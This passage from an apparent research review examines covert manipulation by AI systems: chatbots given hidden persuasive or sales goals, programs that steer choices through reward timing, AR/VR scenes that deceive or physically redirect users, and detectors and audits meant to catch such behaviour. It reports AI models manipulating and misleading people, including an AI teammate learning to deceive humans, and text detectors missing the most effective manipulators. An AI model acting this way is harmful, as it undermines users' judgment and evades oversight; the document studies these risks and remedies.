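In the policy studies, a second AI model searched the replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies when the assistant was told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally successful, with no reliable difference in any of the four policy outcomes. Sabour and colleagues also found that adding a list of tactics made almost no difference.

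One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. Conversations in which the assistant appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and behaviour, while those in which it disparaged another group or cast doubt on people's sources of information were more likely to change beliefs. But these are correlations, and an assistant may appeal to fear when a person is already resisting, in which case the appeal would not have caused the failure.

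Another reason is that the count may miss what persuades people. None of the eight tactics covers leaving out a relevant fact, so the savings assistant would have scored zero. The counting model was also much less reliable on borderline cases, matching human raters only 57 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent agreement with experts on clear cases.

Even the agent without the list was told to consider the weaknesses associated with the user's personality and then select a strategy. Sabour and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a hidden objective alone is enough to sway people. The experiment shows that a list adds little to a model already told to look for weak points, and with such small groups it could have missed a modest benefit.

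In the Google DeepMind studies, instructing the model to use tactics made it more successful on three of the twelve outcomes, one in finance and two in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't say whether the model used more tactics where the instructions helped.

Giving a model a goal can also be enough to make it use some manipulative tactics. In conversations with simulated users, a model told only to help the user decide used at least one tactic in 1.9 percent of its replies. When it was given a side to argue for, but not told to manipulate, it used at least one in 22.3 percent.

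Most people did not object to the assistants they talked to. In the purchase scenarios, 87 percent of those who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agent called it helpful, compared with 79 percent for the agent that had the list and 98 percent for the neutral agent. When asked for their overall impressions, 13 percent of those who talked to the manipulative agent and 29 percent of those whose agent had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The list may have made the influence easier to notice but no more effective, though the difference between 13 and 29 percent could be chance. Fewer people noticed anything in the emotional scenarios.

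### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to the recipe chatbot that slips arguments for a tax reform into its answers. They built a general-purpose chatbot with web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota took part. Participants spent four weeks getting to know the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations with it, on any subject.

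For 1,422 participants chosen at random, the researchers added a confidential instruction to the chatbot's system prompt to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end 632 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers chose this subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday concerns.

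The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about payments of $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point for the hidden arguments and 21 for the open conversation. The large effect of open persuasion is consistent with nine trials, cited by Velez and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

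Many participants never saw a hidden argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations in the treated group, and only a third of that group had seen a mention after five weeks. The researchers then put an economic news story and economic topic suggestions on everyone's home page. That raised the share to 60 percent by the end, which they estimate would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

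Participants whose chatbot was covertly persuading them were slightly more likely than others to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages. The evidence that hidden persuasion drives customers away therefore comes from what people said they would do, not from how much they used the chatbot.

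### Why the results differ so much

The three sets of results can't simply be ranked, because they have different baselines. Sabour and colleagues compared an assistant with a hidden goal to honest advice, Akbulut and colleagues compared one to slanted cards, and Velez and colleagues compared one to a chatbot that seldom mentioned the subject.

In the purchase scenarios, Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agent raised the average rating of its target from 5.5 to 7.0, while with the neutral agent it rose only from 5.5 to 5.7. The two groups ended about 0.48 standard deviations apart, 14 times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Good advice accounts for little of this difference, since the rating hardly changed with the neutral agent.

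Low stakes probably made people easier to sway in the first two sets of experiments. They had nothing to lose by changing a rating on behalf of an imaginary user, and a $1 bonus is little to risk. People with real savings at stake might wait or ask a relative. But people also have nothing to lose by changing an answer about basic income, and participants in the same experiment did so readily after one open conversation.

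The subject may also matter, since most people have at least a loose opinion about government payments and nobody has one about an invented fund. But the tenfold gap between the hidden and open arguments can't be due to the subject or the stakes, because both were about basic income.

Part of that gap comes from who raised the topic. People in the first two sets of experiments came to discuss the topic of the assistant's hidden goal, while the chatbot in the eight-week experiment had to wait for a chance to bring it up. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received an argument for the assigned side was 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

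Some of the rest may be due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a hidden remark could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a suitable opening within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. This is only weak evidence of fading, because those people were not a random group.

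Conversations with a hidden argument also contained less text about basic income. The sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, which stayed on the subject throughout. Adding more brief remarks did not seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.9 hidden arguments, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but the effect on them was no larger. A sustained discussion may have an effect that a few scattered remarks can't produce.

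A pilot study on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had secretly told either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the basic income arguments, although the slant was just as hidden. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to nearly zero after nine. The pilot was not preregistered and concerned a different subject, but it suggests that hidden persuasion works much better when users raise the topic.

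### Politics, purchases and scale

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which users or outside auditors would be more likely to notice.

This is convincing for politics. The researchers chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to use the chatbot and added extra openings, and still found little effect. They also cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. However, they acknowledge that their instruction was deliberately restrained, that they did not train the model to persuade, and that participants knew they might encounter persuasive information.

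The argument is much weaker for purchases and personal advice, because users bring up the topic themselves, as they did with the savings assistant. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that 61.2 percent of people who shopped for a book with a chatbot that covertly promoted certain titles picked a promoted one, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used a search page that ranked such titles near the top.

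The small effect on political views is therefore reassuring mainly about hidden goals unrelated to the user's question, and is weak evidence about advisers whose hidden goal concerns that question. The evidence on such advisers comes mostly from short, low-stakes sessions, and King warns that Google DeepMind's laboratory results do not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. An eight-week trial in which people asked about purchases they meant to make would be far more informative.

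Another reply to Velez and colleagues is that small effects add up. If ten million voters used a chatbot with the same instruction, a 1-point effect would change 100,000 answers, with a 95 percent interval from 160,000 changes in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one. However, the chatbot in the experiment argued against each participant's existing view, whereas a real campaign would push in one direction and could win over only people who did not already agree. With more users, more people could also compare transcripts and notice a pattern.

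Velez and colleagues accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election, where a few extra votes can change the result. In commerce, even a small effect would benefit a sponsor, who profits from every extra sale.

### Separating the hiding from the goal

None of these experiments shows how much of the effect came from keeping the goal hidden. Sabour and colleagues' neutral and manipulative agents differed in which options they favoured as well as in whether they hid a goal. An agent that admitted it was promoting the subscription product might have done almost as well. In the Google DeepMind studies, both the model and the cards favoured one option and participants weren't told, so the comparison shows how much conversation adds to the effect of slanted information. The hidden and open arguments about basic income differed in length, timing and who raised the subject.

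In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy, and varied only what people read on the screen. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those told they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. In that group, support rose by only 6.3 points.

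Revealing the instructions halved the effect. But everyone in the experiment knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, so its aim was never fully hidden. The notice also revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal at once, so people may have reacted more to that order than to the aim. Disclosure may work less well for shopping. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people who picked a promoted title only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

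In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rated the assistant's advice again after learning of its hidden incentive. The second ratings show how people judge the advice in hindsight, but not what they would have done if they had known from the start.

To measure the effect of hiding an assistant's goal, an experiment would have to vary the goal and the disclosure separately. It could randomly assign savers with real money to four groups. Half the savers would talk to an honest assistant and half to one instructed to steer them into the risky fund. Within each half, some would hear nothing about commissions, while the others would first read a true statement about whether the assistant's owner earned one. The invented figures below show the share of each group that chooses the fund.

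| | No statement | True statement about commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant | 20% | 20% |
| Assistant told to fill the fund | 50% | 35% |

The hidden goal raises the share from 20 to 50 percent, while the same goal pursued openly raises it to 35 percent. Hiding the goal therefore accounts for 15 points of the 30-point increase. The experiment also needs a group that uses the honest assistant and reads a statement about commissions, because reading the statement might by itself make people more trusting or more wary.

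The two sponsored groups would need the same model and instructions, and the model should not be told who had read the statement. The conversations would still differ, because people who know about a commission may ask harder questions. The result should include that difference, since hiding a goal also keeps people from asking about it. Afterwards, the researchers would have to ask everyone what they thought the assistant was trying to do, because some people in the group with no statement would have guessed its goal.

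The fund should also suit only some of the savers. If the statement deterred savers equally whether or not the fund suited them, it would have made people more suspicious without helping them judge the advice. If it mainly deterred those the fund didn't suit because they would need their money soon, it would have restored some of the judgment that the hidden goal had weakened.

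## Manipulation through virtual, augmented and physical surroundings

The assistants in these experiments steered people through conversation. A system that controls someone's surroundings can also steer them without conversation, by changing what they perceive, which options they have, or what reward each option brings. The budgeting app could have started the fund's chart after the bad year, left the dull savings account off its menu, or given small bonuses for visiting the fund's page. Like other nudges, these arrangements can be harmless or manipulative, depending on their purpose and their effect on the person's judgment.

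### Steering choices with rewards alone

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested how far a program could steer people without using language. In one task, a person chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether it had earned a cent. The program decided beforehand which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

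The program could still choose the timing of the rewards, and people saw only the result for the square they picked. It placed the target's rewards in rounds when people were likely to choose the target. Once they had settled on it, the program placed the other square's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to choose that square, so if they did try it, they usually found nothing. Every result they saw was genuine, but the program had selected which ones they would see, much as the savings adviser selected which true facts to present.

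Training such a program directly on people would have taken far too many rounds, so the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate human choices. The network had no more than ten memory units and learned from records of 484 people who had done the task without interference. The steering program then learned by trial and error against this network. When 157 new people faced the steering program, they chose the target 70 percent of the time, whereas people with no preference would choose it half the time.

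In a test of attention, people saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common ones, which made up 90 percent, but not for the rare ones. The program could decide only when the rare shapes appeared, and it could not see how anyone responded. It put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people tend to make mistakes. The 139 people who saw the shapes in its order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order.

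The researchers also used a ten-round investment game. In each round, the person received 20 units and could give any number of them to the program, which received triple that amount and chose how much to return. The training method works for whatever goal the program's owner sets. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, played with 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut back once they trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, played with 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did.

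This is an early result about very simple choices. People played for cents, had no reason to care which square they picked, and could learn about the squares only from rewards that the program controlled, whereas someone choosing a savings fund can look it up elsewhere. But the result shows that a program can covertly steer people's choices without using language or a powerful model.

### What watching the person adds

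The program in the reward task adapted to each person's choices. A later competition gives some idea of how much this helped. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes the competition, which invited academic teams to bias people's choices in the same task, with 25 rewards on each side.

The most effective entry was a rule that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem wrote by hand, on the hunch that people like patterns. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes the rule. At first, every second click on the target earned a reward, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other side, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, about as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' trained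 program.

Other entries used fixed schedules, which ignored what the person did. The two versions of the pattern rule beat a leading fixed schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points (95 percent intervals), which implies that the fixed schedule reached about 65 percent. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the shift away from 50 percent did not require observing the person. This estimate is rough because the entries also differed in their tactics.

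Knowing how people in general choose may matter more. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program against a simple textbook learning rule, then tested it on their imitation of human players. It reached 58.1 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the program trained on the imitation.

The organisers concluded that mathematical models of choice are more effective than psychological principles for steering people. This seems to contradict the success of the pattern rule, but the two papers may describe different parts of the competition, which had separate tracks for fixed and adaptive entries.

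The pattern rule also cost people a little money. Those who faced it earned about 25 cents, no more than they would have by choosing at random. The people it swayed least, who kept trying both sides, found about three more rewards than the rest.

Some people are easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues classify 36 percent of people as resistant, and find that a person's earlier pattern of choices predicts susceptibility fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6 in absolute value. A company with such records could pick out easy targets before trying to steer them.

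Pairing people up would give a cleaner measure of how much it helps the program to watch a person's choices. The program would adapt its rewards to the first person in each pair, and the second would get exactly the same sequence. Only the first person's rewards would respond to their own choices, so any difference between the two people's choices would come from the adaptation.

### The feedback-loop argument

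This matters because the best-known argument about AI and immersive media depends on adaptation. Rosenberg borrows it from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system on course toward a goal. A thermostat compares the temperature of a house with the one its owner has set, turns the heat up or down, and measures again. In Rosenberg's version, the house is a person and the temperature setting is whatever a sponsor has paid for. Cameras and microphones do the job of the thermometer, and a conversational AI system does the job of the heater. The system repeats a cycle:

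1. It tries to influence one person.
2. It senses how that person reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics to the reaction.
4. It tries again, and continues until it gets as close to the goal as it can.

Rosenberg concedes that a good salesperson also does this in ordinary conversation, but argues that a machine could do it better. Software can detect changes in pupil size and facial colour that are too faint for a human observer, and it can record which arguments worked on each customer. The customer can't read the machine in return, because any emotion on a simulated face is fake.

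These advantages are plausible, and Rosenberg cites research on some of them, such as reading emotions from faces. But the argument also depends on the whole cycle working, which Rosenberg supports with reasoning rather than an experiment. A thermostat works because its thermometer measures exactly what the owner cares about and more heat reliably makes a house warmer. People's reactions are harder to measure and predict. Wide pupils may mean that someone likes the car, or only that the room is dark. In the companion-app experiment, people whom the chatbot had annoyed sent it more messages, which a badly designed system would count as success.

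Clicks and purchases are much clearer signals than facial expressions, and Dezfouli and colleagues' program needed no other data. An ordinary shopping app may therefore be closer to a working feedback loop for manipulation than glasses that read their wearer's expression. Trust is a less clear signal than clicks and purchases, but clearer than facial expressions. In a trivia game described in *Learning to Lie*, an AI teammate secretly working against three humans learned to model how their trust in it changed, and used the model to mislead the group.

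### When virtual objects pass for real

Augmented reality adds computer-generated objects to a person's view of a real place. Simple smart glasses only lay text or pictures over the view. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) reserves the term "true" augmented reality for systems whose objects seem to be part of the place.

Psychologists call the underlying process distal attribution, which means experiencing a sensation as something out in the world. When a hiker's stick sinks into mud, she feels pressure in her hand but perceives soft ground ahead, and adjusts her step. Early research at the US Air Force Research Laboratory identified conditions under which people treat virtual objects this way:

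- The object stays in its proper place in three-dimensional space.
- The person can interact with it naturally, as with real things.
- It interacts believably with real objects, so that a virtual book does not sink into a real desk.
- Sight, sound and touch agree in time. A delay of 70 milliseconds could be enough to spoil the effect.

A virtual object can seem real without looking perfect. A table in a dark room shows little visual detail but seems entirely real until someone's leg passes through it. Rosenberg judges that Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 headsets now meet the conditions well enough for consumers. This is an expert's opinion about the technology, and it does not show how often people wearing the headsets would mistake a virtual object for a real one.

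In one of Rosenberg's examples of how advertisers could use such objects, a sports fan sees a passer-by in a team jersey that advertises a bar a few blocks ahead, while other people in the street see something else. A simulated salesperson in a shop could have a face that slightly resembles each customer's own, which research suggests makes people more trusting. The system could also brighten the aisle with the expensive products, or cover a homeless encampment with a virtual construction fence. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (2023) also includes altering what shoppers see to bias what they buy among the advertising techniques that researchers have identified.

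Rosenberg's fullest example takes place in a café. A man wearing augmented-reality glasses is thinking of buying a car, and a carmaker has paid the company that runs the glasses to target him. While he looks away, the system puts a simulated couple at the next table, and he takes them for real people. They make small talk until his gaze or a slight smile shows that he is listening, then say how happy they are with their new car. They talk about performance if he seems interested in the engine, and stop discussing the sound system if his attention drifts.

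The budgeting app hid only its goal, while the café system also hides who is speaking and that the conversation responds to him. He can't discount the praise as advertising, and he may trust it more because nobody seems to be selling him anything.

The scene is easier to fake than it may appear because he never touches the couple, and touch is what most easily reveals that an object is virtual. The illusion could still easily fail if a waiter walked through one of them or a friend without glasses asked why he was staring at an empty table. Anyone who discovered the deception this way might start to doubt other strangers too, which would hurt the company's next campaign. The example shows how the technology could fit together, not what sponsors are doing now.

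### Moving a person's body

Researchers have much firmer evidence that a headset can change where people walk. A person using virtual reality may need to explore a large virtual building while staying in a small room. Because the headset replaces their whole view, redirected walking can make this possible by slightly rotating or shifting the scene as they move. For example, if the scene turns 20 percent further than the person does, they need to turn only 75 degrees to see a 90-degree turn.

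Designers usually try to keep such changes too small to notice, partly because larger ones can make people feel sick. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (Williams, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) says the limit varies between people and with their experience and the headset's field of view. In the study, people made turns in hundreds of trials, and dim lighting made no significant difference to what they noticed. Stronger redirection was associated with slightly less steady gaze and posture, both of which most modern headsets can record.

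The researchers hope these signals will replace hours of calibration. The correlations were small, but if the method works, a headset could use the signals to keep redirection comfortable, and a malicious app could use them to keep redirection just below the level the wearer would notice.

*The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (Tseng, Khamis and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier attack called the "human joystick". Security researchers tested it on 64 people who thought they were just trying out games. After letting each person play undisturbed, the researchers moved the virtual scene forward by one centimetre a second, for a total of 1.9 metres. Fifty-six people followed it across the real room to a spot the researchers had chosen, without noticing. Thirteen walked into a wall. The attack worked on 51 of 54 people in games that gave players a reason to stay near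 a virtual object, but on only five of ten in a game that gave them no such reason.

The program behind this attack didn't learn anything or react to the player. It worked because people physically moved across the room as they tried to stay in place in the game. The only belief it affected was their sense of where they stood, and they didn't notice. Being able to lead someone into a wall is a serious safety problem, but it is weak evidence that a headset could change someone's vote or choice of savings account.

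Consent is also more complicated here than in conversation. Tseng and colleagues distinguish between whether people know that a system is redirecting them, whether they can feel it, and whether they know its purpose. A player may happily agree to redirection she can't feel, since feeling it would spoil the game. She has authorised hidden influence, but only to keep her inside the room, so an app that used her permission to walk her toward a staircase would be acting without her consent.

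To explore such abuse, Tseng and colleagues held two workshops with eight researchers and designers, and built two demonstration apps by repurposing published techniques. The workshops produced ideas about possible injuries but can't show how likely they are. An attacker may not need to get an app onto the headset, since *False Reality* (2025) describes physical attacks that disturb virtual reality systems without access to their software.

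### Whether immersion makes manipulation stronger

Rosenberg expects AI characters in augmented reality to seem far more real than those on flat screens, and warns that the feedback loop could become the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed. Some evidence supports the first prediction. People in virtual reality take a longer route to avoid a virtual pit even though they know the floor is solid.

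But those people know that what they see isn't real. Tseng and colleagues point out that such illusions come from perception and do not directly affect higher thinking. Someone can flinch from a virtual pit without believing it is there, and might likewise enjoy a lifelike salesman's company without believing what he says about a car. The café case is more worrying because the man falsely believes the couple are real customers and reasons from that belief.

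Subtle changes to real surroundings may also have less effect than people fear. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many nudging experiments that found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.14, after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Their own pattern rule had an effect of 1.16. The two figures have different baselines, but the gap is large, most likely because the people choosing between squares had no other evidence to go on, while a shopper in a brightly lit aisle still has a budget, a shopping list and some idea of what she likes.

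If that is right, immersion would strengthen manipulation mainly by giving a system control over more of the evidence a person uses. A budgeting app controls one screen, while a virtual reality headset controls nearly everything its wearer sees, but only while it is on. Augmented-reality glasses worn all day could shape what people saw in shops and streets, and would make it harder for them to check one source against another.

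Testing this would require presenting the same pitch, with the same hidden goal, in a headset and on an ordinary screen. *Is It Real?* (2026) includes part of this design. It told 26 people they were evaluating task-assistance apps for the Vision Pro, and hid attacks in the apps, including virtual obstacles along a walking route. Everyone wore the headset, so a comparison would need another group using a screen.

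Robots and home speakers call for a similar comparison, because when a robot talks someone into a risky choice, its body may have helped, or the same words from a speaker might have worked just as well. Speakers can also limit the options a user hears. Reading out a list takes time, so a speaker asked for coffee filters can name a single brand, and the user may not think to ask about others. Smart glasses can time a recommendation to what the user is doing. Meta has already put models that process live video and sound into its Ray-Ban glasses, and an assistant that can see a shop shelf can recommend a product just as the user reaches for the one beside it.

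### Weighing the remedies

Rosenberg's simplest proposal is to make virtual objects placed as advertising glow, shimmer or otherwise stand out, so the sports fan would know at a glance that the jersey was an advertisement. This rule would be easy to check. But about half of the people shown a "Sponsored" label in the Michigan chatbot experiment missed it, so the signal would have to be much harder to overlook than a line of small print. The rule also works best for things that a system adds. It would be hard to apply to brighter lighting, which has no edges to highlight, and would not cover a fence that hides an encampment, because the fence is not promoting a product. A button that briefly showed the wearer the unaltered scene would cover more of these cases.

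Rosenberg wants simulated salespeople to have a distinct appearance, announce when they start promoting something, and name their sponsor. The sponsor's name is probably the most useful of these. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people that they were talking to an AI did not change its effect on them, but showing them its instructions halved that effect. However, a customer who knows that a carmaker sponsors a simulated salesman still doesn't know that its pitch changes in response to her pupils, or that its face includes some of her own features. Rosenberg would ban the use of a person's own features outright, which seems easy to justify because it is hard to think of an honest sales pitch that depends on them.

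Preventing apps from physically steering users calls for technical limits more than labels. In the human joystick study, researchers had switched off the headset's warning about the edge of the play area. A manufacturer could stop apps from changing that warning and limit how far any app moves the scene relative to the real room.

The most ambitious proposal is to ban companies from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes. The ban has to be limited to persuasion because a good tutor also watches how a student reacts and tries another explanation. But this limit makes the ban hard to enforce, since somebody would have to establish what the system was adapting for. A narrower rule, which Rosenberg also suggests, would stop platforms from tracking people's emotional reactions through voice, face or other bodily signals. Inspectors could check whether such data reach the part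 of the system that chooses what to say, though they would still have to allow for headsets that track the eyes for ordinary purposes, such as selecting menu items.

Neither version would stop a company from learning in advance what influences people. In the reward task, a rule against reacting to the person would have lowered the share choosing the target only from about 70 percent to about 65 percent. Rosenberg would also ban platforms from storing what they observe about each user's behaviour, which would make it harder to profile individual users. But a company could still test a thousand sales pitches on paid volunteers, find the one that works best on first-time car buyers, and play it to every such buyer without watching any of them.

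## Detecting manipulation and warning the user

A rule against hidden sales pitches does little good if nobody can tell when an assistant is making one. The saver could not tell from her own conversation with the budgeting app. Someone checking the app on her behalf could look at three kinds of evidence:

- The text of a conversation may contain false statements, threats, flattery or invented deadlines. It does not reveal why the assistant wrote them, or what it would have written to somebody else.
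- A comparison of many conversations, with real users or with matched test accounts, can show that the assistant treats some products or customers differently. It does not reveal whether anyone wanted that.
- The inside of the system, meaning its instructions, its training data and the model's internal activity, can reveal the goal itself. Outsiders seldom get to see it.

The time available for detection also matters. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. An audit can take weeks, but a warning that reaches the saver before she deposits her money has to come from a monitor that works within seconds.

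### What a transcript can reveal

Most automatic detectors give a language model a transcript and a question, such as whether one speaker is deceiving the other, and the model returns a score. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tests whether such scores track what happens to the person in the conversation.

The PUPPET dataset draws on 1,035 people recruited in the United States and Britain. Each person picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The person then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

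The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six versions of the assistant. Two had a harmful hidden incentive, such as getting people to spend more or give up more personal data, two had a hidden incentive meant to do the user good, and two were ordinary assistants. The four with hidden incentives were also instructed to use manipulative tactics. Half of the six versions had a profile of the user. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high when the hidden incentive was harmful.

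GPT-4o then scored every transcript, using prompts from earlier detection projects. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the shift (−0.05 to 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the assistant had been, had a correlation of 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that the frequency of tactics does not predict success.

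Even a perfect detector might have correlated only weakly with the result, because the researchers counted movement away from the assistant's target as well as toward it, and ordinary assistants changed people's minds too. The detectors may still detect manipulation, but a company can't use these scores to work out which conversations did the most damage.

Shen and colleagues therefore asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The best model's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for a guess that nobody would change their mind. Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse than that guess. Telling the models about the person's age, values and personality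 did not reliably help.

People also find transcripts hard to judge. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale and gave the same score to only six. They agreed on 13 when they rated how far the assistant was pursuing a hidden incentive, perhaps because that question is narrower.

A detector can also miss manipulation. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) had honest and malicious assistants advise simulated users about eight kinds of decision. A detector that answered yes or no almost never flagged an honest assistant, but it missed 73 percent of the malicious ones. The researchers then asked for a score from 0 to 10 and set a low threshold for calling an assistant manipulative, which cut the miss rate to 20 percent. A lower threshold generally flags more honest assistants too.

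Malicious assistants that planned their approach before speaking received lower manipulation scores, yet simulated users went along with them more often. Because the users were simulated and the conversations very short, the percentages may not carry over to real services. The pattern still suggests that text detectors may do worst on the most effective manipulators.

### Why most alarms can be false

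Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. These are the results for a million conversations:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
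| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms are right, which is under 2 percent. There are so many honest conversations that 5 percent of them far outnumber all the manipulative ones. If *p* is the share of conversations that are manipulative, *h* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest conversations that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

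*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more manipulation barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 manipulative conversations would be right in under 2 percent of its alarms. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but for half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one in every 1,100 honest conversations.

Only a large test can show that a detector's false alarm rate is that low. A detector that raised no false alarms in 300 honest conversations could still have a true rate as high as 1 percent. At that rate, if it caught 27 percent of manipulative conversations, as the strict detector in the simulated study did, under 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

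Running a second detector on the flagged conversations could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about a quarter of the conversations flagged by both would be manipulative. But two detectors that read the same text are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 conversation in 10 were manipulative, two thirds of the first detector's alarms would be correct. So the same detector could be nearly useless on a general chatbot but quite informative on an app that investigators already suspect.

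Alarms are also more informative when someone totals them by company. If an app pressured every customer in ways the detector recognised, it would trigger about 900 alarms in 1,000 conversations, compared with about 50 for an honest app. A single alarm would be weak evidence, but a total that high would be hard to explain as false alarms. But an app that pressured only 2 percent of its customers would trigger about 67 alarms, and an honest app with slightly pushier wording might trigger as many.

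### Comparing matched accounts

Adding up alarms would not expose the budgeting app if none of its conversations triggered one. Every statement in the saver's transcript is true, and the tone is polite. An expert might notice that the assistant left out the fund's earlier loss, but any adviser might omit one fact for brevity. Someone who can observe only the app's behaviour has to check what it leaves out in other conversations to tell whether the omission is part of a pattern.

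An audit of the app could go as follows:

1. The auditors find two funds with similar risks and similar past losses. Only one of them pays the app's owner a commission.
2. They open test accounts in pairs. Both accounts in a pair have the same savings, age and plans, but one asks about the sponsored fund and the other about the unsponsored one.
3. Before starting, they decide what to count, such as whether a reply mentions a bad year.
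4. They run both accounts at the same time, in case the system prompt changes, and use many pairs, because replies vary by chance.

Suppose the assistant mentions the bad year in 60 percent of conversations about the unsponsored fund and 5 percent of those about the sponsored one. Each conversation could pass for ordinary advice on its own, but comparing the two groups would reveal the bias.

The auditors could also keep the fund the same and vary the customer. An AI that gave the same advice no matter how soon customers needed their money would show the indifference that Klenk describes. If the AI recommends the fund more often to people who write as though they trust everything they read, it may be targeting them.

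Small differences require a great many conversations. With the usual standards, which allow a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and an 80 percent chance of finding one that is, the number needed in each group is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates of recommendation. If the assistant recommends the unsponsored fund in half of all conversations, the numbers are these:

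| Rate for the sponsored fund | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 80% | 36 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 52% | 9,800 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many test conversations. A sponsor with enough customers could profit from a rise of 2 percentage points, but an outsider would need nearly 20,000 test conversations to detect it.

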